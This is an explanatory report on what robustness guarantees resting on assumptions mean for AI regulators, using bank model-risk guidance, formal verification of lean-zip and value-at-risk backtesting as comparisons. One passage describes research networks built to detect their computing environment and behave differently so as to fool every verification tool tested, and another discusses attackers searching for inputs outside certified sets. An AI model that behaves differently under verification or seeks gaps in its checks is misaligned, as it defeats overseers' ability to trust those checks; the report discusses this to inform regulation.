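# What Robustness Guarantees That Rest on Assumptions Should Mean to AI Regulators

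## What a conditional guarantee promises and leaves out

A conditional guarantee is a claim that a system behaves acceptably as long as stated assumptions hold. A developer may prove that an image classifier gives the same answer when the pixels change only slightly. A lender may show that a credit model stays accurate if next year's applicants resemble last year's to a stated degree. Such claims can be correct and still mislead, because people tend to leave out the assumptions when they pass the claims on to those who rely on them.

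Mobile phone advertising offers a simple example. Apple promoted several iPhone models as water resistant at depths of one to four metres for up to 30 minutes. According to AGCM's *Apple fined 10 million for misleading and aggressive commercial practices* (2020), a notice from Italy's competition authority, the advertisements did not make clear that this held only under specific conditions, such as laboratory tests in still, pure water. The €10 million fine also covered Apple's refusal of warranty service for phones damaged by liquids. Samsung's Australian advertisements went further and showed phones in pools and in the sea. After Samsung admitted misleading buyers, a court ordered it to pay A$14 million. Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, said that after use in a pool or the sea, the charging port could corrode and stop working if the owner charged the phone while it was still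 wet.

### The general form

Conditional guarantees differ a great deal in their mathematics, but most of them fit one sentence:

For every condition u in a set U, the loss L(u) is at most c, with confidence 1 − δ.

Here u is an outside condition that the system's owner does not control, such as an image, a population of borrowers or a path of interest rates. The uncertainty set U contains all the conditions the guarantee covers. L measures how badly the system performs under a condition. It can be measured in money or errors, or set to 0 for acceptable performance and 1 for unacceptable. The upper limit on L is c. A certificate is a mathematical proof or statistical bound showing that L stays at or below c for every u in U.

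The guarantee is strong because it holds for every member of U, so nobody needs to know which member will turn up or how likely each one is. Its weakness is that it covers only members of U. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, write the standard version as an implication: if the true parameter lies in the set, then the cost stays below the worst-case value. If the parameter lies outside the set, the guarantee puts no limit on the loss, which might be slightly above c or ruinous.

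The confidence term is easy to misread as the chance that the system works. Usually δ is the chance that the procedure behind the guarantee went wrong, for instance because it drew an unlucky sample. Take a planner who estimates the average travel time on a road from N past trips. If the trips are independent draws from one distribution, and extreme delays are rare enough, the true average lies within

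γ = σ √(2 ln(2/δ) / N)

of the sample average with probability at least 1 − δ, where σ describes the spread of the trip times. With σ at 10 minutes, 100 trips and δ at 5%, γ comes to about 2.7 minutes. The planner can take U to be the interval of 2.7 minutes either side of the sample average and choose a route that is acceptable throughout it. But the 95% has conditions of its own. Once roadworks start, the old trips no longer come from the same distribution as tomorrow's, and the planner has no 95% left.

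Many machine-learning systems lack a provable error bound that is tight enough to be useful. Kurtz and van Parys point out that a neural network's predictions may be accurate nearly all the time even though the only provable bound is vastly larger than the typical error. If U, the set of cases the guarantee covers, is wide enough to allow for errors as large as the provable bound, it includes cases so bad that the guaranteed cap, c, is useless. If U is based on the typical error instead, the cap is attractive, but there is no rigorous reason to think that the truth lies inside U. Since a developer can always lower c by shrinking U, a regulator who compares two caps without comparing the sets learns very little.

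The point applies beyond AI. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argued that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim must be explicit about which ones it covers. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri et al., 2026) applies the same rule to AI. It requires a robustness claim to name the system, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the criterion for passing, so "this model is robust" is incomplete because it names only the system.

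### Kinds of uncertainty set

Much of the research on image classifiers uses a ball around an input. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) define it in *No Soundness in the Real World* as {x : ‖x − x*‖ₚ ≤ ε}, the set of inputs x whose distance from a given input x* is at most ε, where p specifies how to measure distance. Around a photograph, the ball contains every version whose pixel changes are small enough. It need not match what people regard as a small change. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that such sets are unlikely to cover a rotated or shifted image.

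A ball around a data distribution contains whole populations. One common version includes every distribution within a stated Wasserstein distance of the original. This is roughly the smallest average distance the data points would have to move to turn one population into the other. The ball is meant to cover limited distribution shift, the difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use.

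Other sets don't involve distance. A bank stress test uses a short list of scenarios, each a path for variables such as unemployment and house prices. A recession slightly different from every listed one is outside the set, even if it is reasonable to hope that the bank would survive it too. An operating domain describes circumstances in words or limits, such as still water down to four metres, or motorways in daylight for a driving system. A list of threats sets out the attacks that a defence is meant to withstand. It rests on assumptions about what an attacker can know and do, which security researchers call a threat model.

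These sets differ in how easily an operator can tell that a case falls outside them. Software can measure a file and refuse it if it is too large, and a camera can detect darkness. But an operator who receives an image does not know which clean photograph, if any, it started from, so they cannot measure how far it has been altered. When the set is a ball of distributions, no single loan applicant is inside or outside it. A lender can detect a shift only after seeing many applicants, and by then it has already decided on them. An operator may not discover an attack missing from the list of threats until after it has succeeded.

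### Four questions behind one guarantee

A guarantee protects people only if the proof is correct, the running system matches the one in the proof, the set of cases it covers includes what will happen, and the guaranteed property matters. One piece of software shows that some of these conditions can hold while others fail.

Lean is a programming language whose tools also check mathematical proofs, including proofs about programs. In early 2026, AI rewrote zlib, a compression library, in Lean and proved the new version, lean-zip, correct. That March, the language's chief architect presented it as proved "for every possible input" (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). The theorem on a later slide is that decompressing the compressed version of data returns the original if the data is smaller than 1 GiB, about a billion bytes.

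Machine checking helps most with establishing that a proof is right, though the checker is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 somebody published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) records that Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every step, accepted it, as did an independent checker. Three days after publication, a researcher traced the result to a bug in the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, since patched, that let a bogus short proof appear as checked. An auditor can sensibly ask which checkers accepted a proof, and in which versions, though neither bug is a reason to distrust machine-checked proofs in general.

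A running system can include code that its proof assumes to be correct or doesn't cover. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs. An AI agent ran about 105 million tests and found no memory errors in the verified code, a remarkable result for software of this type, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses and every Lean proof assumes to be correct. When given an extremely large declared size, the runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then tried to read far more into them. The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, about which nobody had proved anything. A crafted 156-byte file could crash it.

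Neural networks have a subtler version of the same gap. Proofs about them generally concern an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. Szász and colleagues show that in one standard format, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. The answer depends on the order of operations, which can vary with the hardware. They built networks that detect such features of the computing environment and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks fooled every verification tool the researchers tested.

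The inputs a system meets in use may fall outside the set its guarantee covers. A two-gigabyte backup, for example, lies outside the lean-zip theorem. It may well decompress perfectly, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that. The program can easily guard against this by checking the size first, but few AI systems have such a simple boundary.

A guarantee can hold without covering the property that matters. The lean-zip theorem requires only that the original file come back, not that the compressed file be smaller, so a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it. The problem is more serious for classifiers. A typical robustness certificate establishes that the label stays the same throughout a ball, not that the label is right. Cullen and colleagues describe a hypothetical classifier that gives every input the same label, which would be certified at every point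 but useless. An image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified with the wrong label.

Mathematics can settle only whether the proof is correct. A proof starts from a formal description of a system and a set of cases, and derives the cap from them. It cannot establish whether the description fits a particular machine or whether next year's cases will fall inside the set, because these are facts about the world. It also cannot settle whether anyone needs the property. According to the Lean reference manual, a passed check is meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to its intended informal meaning. In de Moura's view, humans still have to read the formal statement and confirm that it is what they meant.

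### How much failure the set leaves out

Simple arithmetic shows what the missing cases can cost. Every failure happens either inside the set or outside it, so

P(failure) = P(failure and inside U) + P(failure and outside U).

The last term cannot exceed the probability of being outside at all, which gives a bound that needs no knowledge of how the system behaves there:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure and inside U) + P(outside U).

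Suppose that a certificate caps the failure rate at 0.1% inside the set, that 2% of real cases fall outside it, and that 30% of those fail. The inside cases contribute at most 0.98 × 0.1%, or 0.098%, to the overall failure rate, and the outside cases contribute 2% × 30%, or 0.6%. The overall rate could therefore reach about 0.7%, seven times the certified rate. If nobody had measured the 30%, the overall rate could be as high as about 2.1%, because every outside case might fail.

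In this example, about six in seven failures come from the 2% of cases that the certificate does not cover. Lowering the certified failure rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would reduce the total failure rate only to about 0.6%. Halving the share of uncovered cases would reduce it to 0.4%, so effort spent on a tighter proof can easily be misplaced.

The 2% is a share of cases only when each case falls inside or outside U separately. If U is a set of distributions, the whole deployment is inside or outside it at once, so the 2% can only be someone's degree of belief that the population has shifted outside U. If it has, the guarantee no longer covers any applicant.

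The argument behind a guarantee can fail as well as the conditions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked this out for catastrophic risks. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", they split the probability in the same way:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

If a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens given a flaw, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Ord and colleagues argue that when the reported figure is so close to zero, practically any correction raises it, even though a flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than reported.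 They recommend adding a second argument that does not share the first one's weak points, because it is less likely that both are flawed than that either one is. The correction matters for claims that severe harm is nearly impossible, but hardly matters for everyday risks. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues start from a similar premise, that one can rarely assert a claim about safety or reliability with certainty.

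### When somebody is looking for the gap

The worked example treats 2% as a stable frequency. That is reasonable for departures from the set caused by fog, worn sensors or a slow change in a shop's customers. These departures occur without regard to where the set's boundary lies, and an operator can estimate their rate from records, at least until conditions change.

An attacker looks for inputs that the guarantee doesn't cover. Honest archives don't declare a size of several exabytes, so records of ordinary use would have put the frequency of the file that crashed lean-zip close to zero, but an attacker needs to write that file only once. Estimates from ordinary use then no longer apply to either number in the calculation. The attacker chooses the share of cases that fall outside the set, and the 30% rises towards 100% because the attacker keeps the inputs that work. For attacked cases,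 the bound permits a failure probability of one, which is correct but uninformative. A regulator can ask instead whether an attacker can get outside the set, what resources that would take, how much damage would follow and how soon someone would notice.

Certificates rule out a whole family of attacks, including methods that nobody has invented yet, whereas earlier defences mostly blocked known attacks and failed against new ones. Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial certificate can improve security, but they worry that the word "guarantee" leads deployers to neglect other protections, while an attacker needs only one route that the certificate leaves open. They add that access to the certificates can help an attacker by showing where a search would be wasted. Few certified systems have left the laboratory, so it is hard to judge how much this harms security in practice. Even so, an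 attacker can search for gaps, so a failure rate measured on ordinary cases should never be used as the failure rate under attack.

### Why finance is a useful comparison

For decades, banks have relied on models that hold only under certain assumptions to price loans and decide how much capital to keep against losses. Their supervisors use the term "model risk" for the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Misuse is important for conditional guarantees because it includes applying a sound model where its assumptions don't hold.

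Validating a model means checking whether it works as intended, under what assumptions and within what limits, which takes much more than rereading the mathematics. Effective challenge is critical analysis by objective experts with enough independence and standing to get the model changed. US supervisors set out their expectations for both in guidance issued in 2011 and again in 2026.

The comparison is useful mainly because banks can check their forecasts of trading losses against the results the next day, and some of the largest failures have left detailed public records. Finance also has departures of both kinds: markets change for reasons unrelated to the model, and people profit from what the model misses. AI regulators will often have less evidence. A trading loss has a date and an amount, whereas a person whom an AI system wrongly turns down for a job may never find out about the mistake.

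## How US bank supervisors handle models: the guidance of 2011 and 2026

In April 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on how banks should manage the risk of relying on models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The detail is in a 21-page attachment, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The guidance was not law, but the agencies described parts of it as supervisory expectations, so banks had reason to treat it as more than advice.

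### Error and misuse

The agencies defined a model broadly, as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. The definition included methods whose inputs were expert opinion, as long as the output was a number.

They gave two main reasons why relying on a model can do harm. The model may contain errors, which can enter anywhere from the theory to the computer code. Or a bank may misuse a sound model, either deliberately, by applying an old model to a new product, or without noticing, when its customers or markets change. Both kinds of misuse take the model outside its uncertainty set. A gradual change in customers is harder to control than a new product, because nobody makes a decision that a colleague could question.

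The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore wanted developers to test a model with extreme inputs and market conditions beyond ordinary expectations, and to record where it became unreliable. If the tests showed a weakness, managers could change the model, rely on it less or restrict its use.

Banks often add a safety margin to allow for doubts about a model. The agencies accepted this but pointed out that an extreme value from a model's distribution is not a cautious choice if the distribution is wrong. For example, a lender might prepare for the worst 1% of years according to a model fitted only to good years.

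### One credit model from design to use

A very small credit scorecard is enough to show the process. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, built one as a test case, with synthetic data and deliberate faults. It uses a single fact about each applicant: utilisation, the share of their available credit that they have already drawn. The scorecard sorts applicants into three bins, divided at 30% and 80%, and gives each bin a weight:

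w = ln[P(bin | good borrower) / P(bin | bad borrower)].

A bin that contains relatively more bad borrowers than good ones gets a negative weight. The weight then determines the probability of default, PD, and the score:

z = −2.0 − 0.8w

PD = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Score = 600 + (20 / ln 2) × ln[(1 − PD) / (50 × PD)].

Each additional 20 points doubles the odds of repayment. The lender approves applicants who score 550 or more, which means a default probability of about 10% or less. An applicant at 90% utilisation falls in the top bin, which has a weight of −0.4. This applicant has a default probability of 15.7% and a score of 536, so the lender rejects the application.

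Suppose a bank built this scorecard from its records of salaried customers. Under the 2011 guidance, the developers would first document its purpose, data and assumptions in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the scorecard to understand how it works and where it might fail. The assumptions would include that new applicants resemble those customers and that high utilisation is still associated with default.

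Validation starts with conceptual soundness. Validators, who should generally be people who neither built the model nor use it, ask whether the theory, data and choice of variables make sense. They compare the model with alternatives and change the inputs slightly to see whether the output jumps. In this scorecard, an applicant who moves from just under 80% utilisation to exactly 80% loses 11.5 points. The bins cause this jump by design, but the validators still have to decide whether it is acceptable for the bank.

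Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank starts using the model. It includes checking that the running software does what the documents describe. In one version of the test case, Ahmadi Achachlouei gave the top bin a weight of +0.7 instead of −0.4. The applicant at 90% utilisation then scores 561 and gets the loan. A second version puts applicants at exactly 80% in the middle bin, which understates their default probability by 4.6 percentage points. They still score below 550, so a validator who compared only the decisions would miss the fault.

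Monitoring also covers changes in the world. If the model works only for certain inputs or market conditions, the bank should watch for signs that conditions are approaching those limits. It should also track overrides, the cases in which staff overrule the model. If loan officers are usually right when they overrule the scorecard, the scorecard probably needs rebuilding.

The third part, outcomes analysis, compares a model's predictions with what happened. One form is backtesting, which uses data from a period not used to build the model and measures outcomes over the same length of time as the forecast. Backtesting a model that predicts defaults within a year therefore requires at least a year of results. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to use early-warning measures in the meantime, but not as a substitute for backtesting.

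In another version of the test case, the developer calls the model's calibration acceptable, but one group of borrowers has 45 defaults where the model predicted 20. If defaults were independent, the typical chance variation around 20 would be at most √20, or about 4.5, so chance could hardly explain an excess of 25. Defaults are not fully independent, because a recession causes many at once, so the validators would want to know whether other groups had worsened too. Either way, they could not call the calibration acceptable.

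The guidance advised banks to stop using a model with a significant deficiency, or to allow it only under very tight constraints, until they resolved the deficiency. If the problem was too deep to fix, they should reject the model. Our bank might exclude the affected group or send those applications to a loan officer. If the marketing department then proposed using the scorecard for self-employed applicants, the bank would have to validate that use too.

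All of this goes into an inventory of the bank's models. Each entry records the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validations. It also records how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. AI developers would do well to copy this last item, because a guarantee that rests on past data weakens with age even if nobody changes the system. The agencies also wanted banks to review every model at least once a year.

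A bank that buys its scorecard may never see the code, and a company that buys an AI system today is in much the same position. The agencies still expected the bank to validate its own use of the product by varying the inputs, comparing the results with other models and checking predictions against its own customers' behaviour. They expected the vendor to supply test results and explain where using the product might be problematic.

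### Who can challenge a model

Validation achieves little if the validators are afraid to report a problem or if nobody has to listen. The guiding principle of the 2011 guidance was therefore effective challenge, which depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence.

Validators have better incentives when they are separate from developers and when their pay depends on the quality of their reviews. The agencies did not require a particular organisational structure. Developers could do some of the validation work if an independent person reviewed it critically, and examiners were to judge independence by actions and outcomes. Competent validators know the business as well as statistics. A validator who has never worked in lending may check every formula in a scorecard but miss that the bank has started lending to a different sort of customer.

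Influence comes from explicit authority, rank and the support of senior managers. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested that one sign of influence is a record of cases in which the bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of validation. This is a good test for AI regulators to use too. If a developer's reviewers have never delayed or restricted anything, its systems may be excellent, but more probably the reviewers lack influence.

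The agencies were sceptical about relying on a model's users to find its faults. Users concentrate on what affects their own results and seldom object to errors in their favour. For example, a scorecard that approves too many people helps the sales team meet its targets, and the defaults come later. Under the guidance, internal auditors were also to check whether validation happened on time, whether the model inventory was complete and whether the validators had the right incentives to report what they found.

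### What changed in April 2026

The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which had adopted the old guidance in 2017, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026, SR 26-2) keeps the three parts of validation and the idea of effective challenge, but is shorter and less demanding.

The 2026 guidance defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method, which excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. In 2011 the agencies had singled out spreadsheets as especially prone to model risk. The exclusion doesn't cover statistical models run in spreadsheets, such as the one JPMorgan used before its "London Whale" losses of 2012. But a chain of simple calculations can also do a lot of damage, and it may now escape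 review because each step looks trivial.

The 2026 guidance also defines model risk more narrowly. The 2011 definition covered "adverse consequences" of decisions based on wrong or misused models, including damage to a bank's reputation, while the new one covers only adverse financial consequences. That suits a supervisor whose main concern is whether banks stay solvent, but it would suit an AI regulator badly, because a faulty scorecard that leads a bank to reject an applicant harms that person even if the bank loses nothing.

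The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they have significant exposure to model risk. Within a bank, scrutiny should depend on a model's materiality, which combines how much business the model affects with what the bank uses it for. A bank may only need to list an immaterial model and watch for changes that would make it material.

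Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, reports that the new guidance drops the yearly review, the list of duties for the board and the explicit call for contingency plans in case a vendor withdraws its model. The new guidance also reduces the long discussion of validators' independence and pay to a requirement that they be independent enough to stay objective.

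The revised guidance allows a bank to use a model before validating it, for instance because of an urgent business need, if the bank tells the people affected about the model's limits and adds controls such as closer monitoring or a cap on use. The 2011 version already allowed this when data were too scarce for validation. The revision adds business urgency as an accepted reason, which seems weaker than data scarcity because a bank in a hurry is also under pressure to overlook problems.

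Both versions tell banks to consider their models together as well as one by one, because several may share the same assumptions, data or methods. For example, a bank's models for mortgages, car loans and credit cards may all assume that unemployment stays low. If unemployment rises, all three can fail at the same time, even if each passed its own validation.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve System economists writing in a personal capacity, extend this concern from one bank to many. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, they argue that AI agents built on a common model share a risk that adding more agents cannot reduce. Suppose that 100 banks each use an agent with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about one bank is affected in an average year, and ten failures in the same year would be extremely rare. If they all stem from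 a flaw in one shared model, the average is still one a year, but all 100 banks fail together in one year out of 100, on average, and none fail in the others. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this shared risk and that supervisors would have to limit dependence on any one model beforehand. Their work is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it gives supervisors a reason to ask who else uses a model but does not justify any particular limit.

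The largest gap in SR 26-2 is that it excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving. A chatbot that reads loan applications is therefore outside its scope. The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a neural network that estimates default risk. For the excluded systems, it states that banks should use their general risk management to decide on controls.

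When the guidance came out, the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on model risk, focusing particularly on generative and agentic AI. Sullivan & Cromwell quote the OCC as saying the request would come "in the near future". It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it.

### The OCC's guide for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order of September 2026, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence, along with their promise and growing capabilities, rather than for machines that outperform every human. The accompanying framework for examiners has sixteen components and applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

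The framework starts with permitted use. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what a system is for and what it is not for, who may start it, which data it can reach and which actions it can take. The bank may also list when a person must review the system's work or suspend it. Such a document is an uncertainty set written in words, and for an agent it has to limit what the system may do as well as what it may receive, because an agent with access to payments can cause a loss from an ordinary input.

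Examiners can then sort systems into tiers by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank has given them and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. SR 26-2 probably would not count the simple agent as a model. The OCC's order of questions is better for AI regulators, because a definition that starts with complexity can miss a simple system with a lot of authority.

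Higher tiers may call for tighter limits on autonomy, more human oversight and more independent validation. Morrison Foerster distinguishes two forms of oversight in the framework. A person "in the loop" approves an output before anyone acts on it, and a person "on the loop" watches the system and can step in. Being "on the loop" is of little use if the system acts faster than the person can react, so the framework refers to a practical ability to intervene.

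The framework lists independent challenge with internal audit among its components for assurance, meaning evidence that the controls still work. It treats the older principles of model risk management as instructive but lets a bank adapt how often and how independently it validates a system. This flexibility is reasonable for a product that its vendor updates every few weeks, because a yearly validation would mostly describe replaced versions, but it also lets a bank decide that it needs less independence.

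The framework is for examiners, and the OCC states that it sets no supervisory expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that the agency doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Most of the framework's recommendations use "may" or "could". Morrison Foerster still recommends it to banks as an indication of what examiners may consider, and a sensible bank will prepare for questions it knows examiners may ask.

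State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that their umbrella group had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners inspecting AI. A month later, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three top US regulators, the Federal Reserve among them, were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

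### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada have taken the opposite approach, and neither country's guidance on model risk excludes generative AI. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority issued SS1/23, which sets out five principles, in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. It covers banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It expects the board to approve the bank's approach to model risk and a named senior manager to be responsible for it. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. It applies to insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods.

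### Whether guidance needs teeth

SR 26-2 states that failure to comply with it will not lead to supervisory criticism, which would have surprised many bankers in 2011. A footnote adds that supervisors can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank skipped a validation therefore has to show that the omission was unsafe, and cannot simply point to the guidance.

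There is a good case for this. A rule that fits a trading firm with thousands of models may waste a small lender's money. Detailed guidance can also reduce validation to producing the documents examiners look for, without anyone thinking hard about the model. The OCC and FDIC have made a similar argument about supervision in general. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that new standards for warnings and enforcement are meant to direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation.

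The difficulty is that a model's assumptions are recorded in its documentation. A credit model that has never been through a recession may produce excellent results for years, and in that time the only sign of trouble is an assumption stated in the documentation, or missing from it. An examiner who waits for a material financial risk to become visible may not act until the loss occurs. Validators are also likely to lose influence, because they can no longer warn a reluctant executive as convincingly that examiners will object.

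Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap the recent limits on examiners' criticism, fearing they would hinder oversight of AI-related risks. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its generative AI, and that the guidance does not excuse banks from answering. It also notes that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit. Supporters of flexibility could use the same examples, since both companies had the required structures on paper.

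Flexibility about method seems easy to defend, because no single test suits both a scorecard and a trading agent. It is harder to see how a bank or the public benefits from making it optional to write down an important model's limits or to give somebody the power to stop it.

### Do supervised models tell the truth?

Some of the evidence on how well supervision of models works is discouraging. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks' credit models in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016). From 2007, once supervisors had approved their models, German banks could use their own estimates of default risk to determine how much capital they needed. A lower estimate meant less capital. Banks introduced the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under standard rules. The economists compared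 the two using loan-level data.

Actual default rates exceeded the estimates that banks used for regulation by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, which is a lot for loans on which a bank might predict defaults of 2%. Loans made under the model-based approach also defaulted more often and lost more money than the others, even though they carried lower capital requirements. This difference is hard to attribute to the financial crisis, because both sets of loans covered the same years, though the crisis could explain why the estimates were too low. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under their own models, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and left it out of the figures they gave supervisors.

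In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found something similar in trading. They used banks' reports of value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss a bank should exceed on only a small share of days. At a 1% level, a bank with accurate estimates would exceed the figure on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. When a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported figure substantially more often in the following quarter. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading operations and when the financial system as a whole was under stress.

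Turbulent markets could reduce banks' capital and cause unexpected losses at the same time, even if the banks reported their risk honestly. To distinguish this explanation from deliberate understatement, the economists used a threshold in the international capital rules at which the benefit of understating risk changes abruptly. Banks' behaviour around the threshold fitted the incentive to save capital, which meant that their risk figures were least informative when supervisors needed them most.

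Neither study measures the effect of SR 11-7, and both concern models that determine a bank's own capital requirement, which gives the bank an unusually strong incentive to understate risk. They do show that official approval of a model, or a duty to report its results, is not enough to prevent banks from understating risk. An AI developer has a comparable incentive when permission to release a product depends on its own safety estimate. Researchers could detect the bias in banking because defaults and trading losses leave records. If an AI system's failures leave no records, a regulator would have to rely much more on the independence of the people who produce the estimate.

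### AI as a validator

Validation takes skilled people a long time, and banks would like AI agents to do some of it. Ahmadi Achachlouei built a scorecard for judging whether the agents help. The usual comparison is between people working alone and people working with an agent. It is misleading if the second group also gets digital records and automatic tests, because the agent then gets credit for improvements that ordinary software could have made.

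Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes comparing an agent with a workflow that has those tools but no AI. An agent gets credit for detection only if it finds a fault that the automatic tests missed. It loses marks for raising false alarms, demanding unnecessary work or accepting a developer's false statement. The test set contains six versions of the scorecard with five faults in total, three of which the automatic tests report. It also includes 14 harmless differences that an overcautious validator might mistake for faults.

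For the November 2026 experiment, Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote five scripted sets of responses instead of using real AI agents. One script was ideal and four had known flaws. One of the flawed scripts only repeated what the automatic tests had found, and another treated whatever the developer had written as true. The four flawed scripts tied on simple measures, each getting four of six cases right and finding three of five faults. The stricter scoring separated them and showed that none had found anything new. After Ahmadi Achachlouei added one more automatic test, the script that repeated the test results rose to five of six cases and four of five faults, although the script itself had not changed.

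The scripts were designed to have these flaws, so the result is about the scoring and doesn't show whether agents are useful. It is still a reason to be wary of impressive figures for AI reviewers. The evaluation also needed validating. Earlier versions passed all of their own checks (15, 41 and 62 respectively), but between them they contained nine defects that could make a poor validator look good.

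A real trial would need many cases. If an agent makes no serious mistake in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is about 22% after 12 such cases, and it takes 299 to bring it down to 1%. Small variations on the same case don't count as independent, so a bank can't reach 299 by changing the numbers in a dozen examples.

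## Value-at-risk: daily testing against losses and the London Whale

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is a threshold for a trading portfolio's losses that holds with a stated probability. At a 99% level over one day, it is the amount v for which

P(loss over the next day > v) = 1%.

Suppose a portfolio's daily profits and losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $10 million. The 99% point for losses lies 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so the 99% VaR is $23.3 million. The bank should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, provided that future results follow the distribution in the model.

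Even when that condition holds, VaR puts no limit on losses beyond the threshold. Two portfolios could both have a VaR of $23.3 million even if one would lose $24 million on its worst days and the other $2.4 billion. Traders can exploit this. A trader who sells insurance against an event with a 0.5% chance of happening each day has a 99% VaR of zero, however large the payout.

### The traffic-light test

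The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, decided in the 1990s to let banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. Since a bank could hold less capital by underestimating its risk, the Committee added a test, which bankers call the traffic-light test. The Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) sets out the procedure.

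At the end of each day, the bank calculates a 99% VaR for its positions. A day later it compares that figure with its result, and a day with a loss larger than the VaR counts as an exception. Every quarter the bank adds up the exceptions from the past 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions (250 × 1%). Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone (now officially amber), and ten or more in the red zone.

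The number of exceptions affects how much capital the bank needs. Under the current rules, set out in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank in the green zone multiplies its model's capital figure by 1.5. The multiplier rises from 1.70 at five exceptions to 1.92 at nine and 2.00 at ten or more. If the model's figure is $1 billion, the bank needs $1.5 billion with four exceptions and $1.7 billion with five. In the red zone, the supervisor can also forbid the bank to use the model. Even a bank with no exceptions therefore needs 50% more capital than its model calculates, which seems a sensible allowance for conditions the model doesn't cover.

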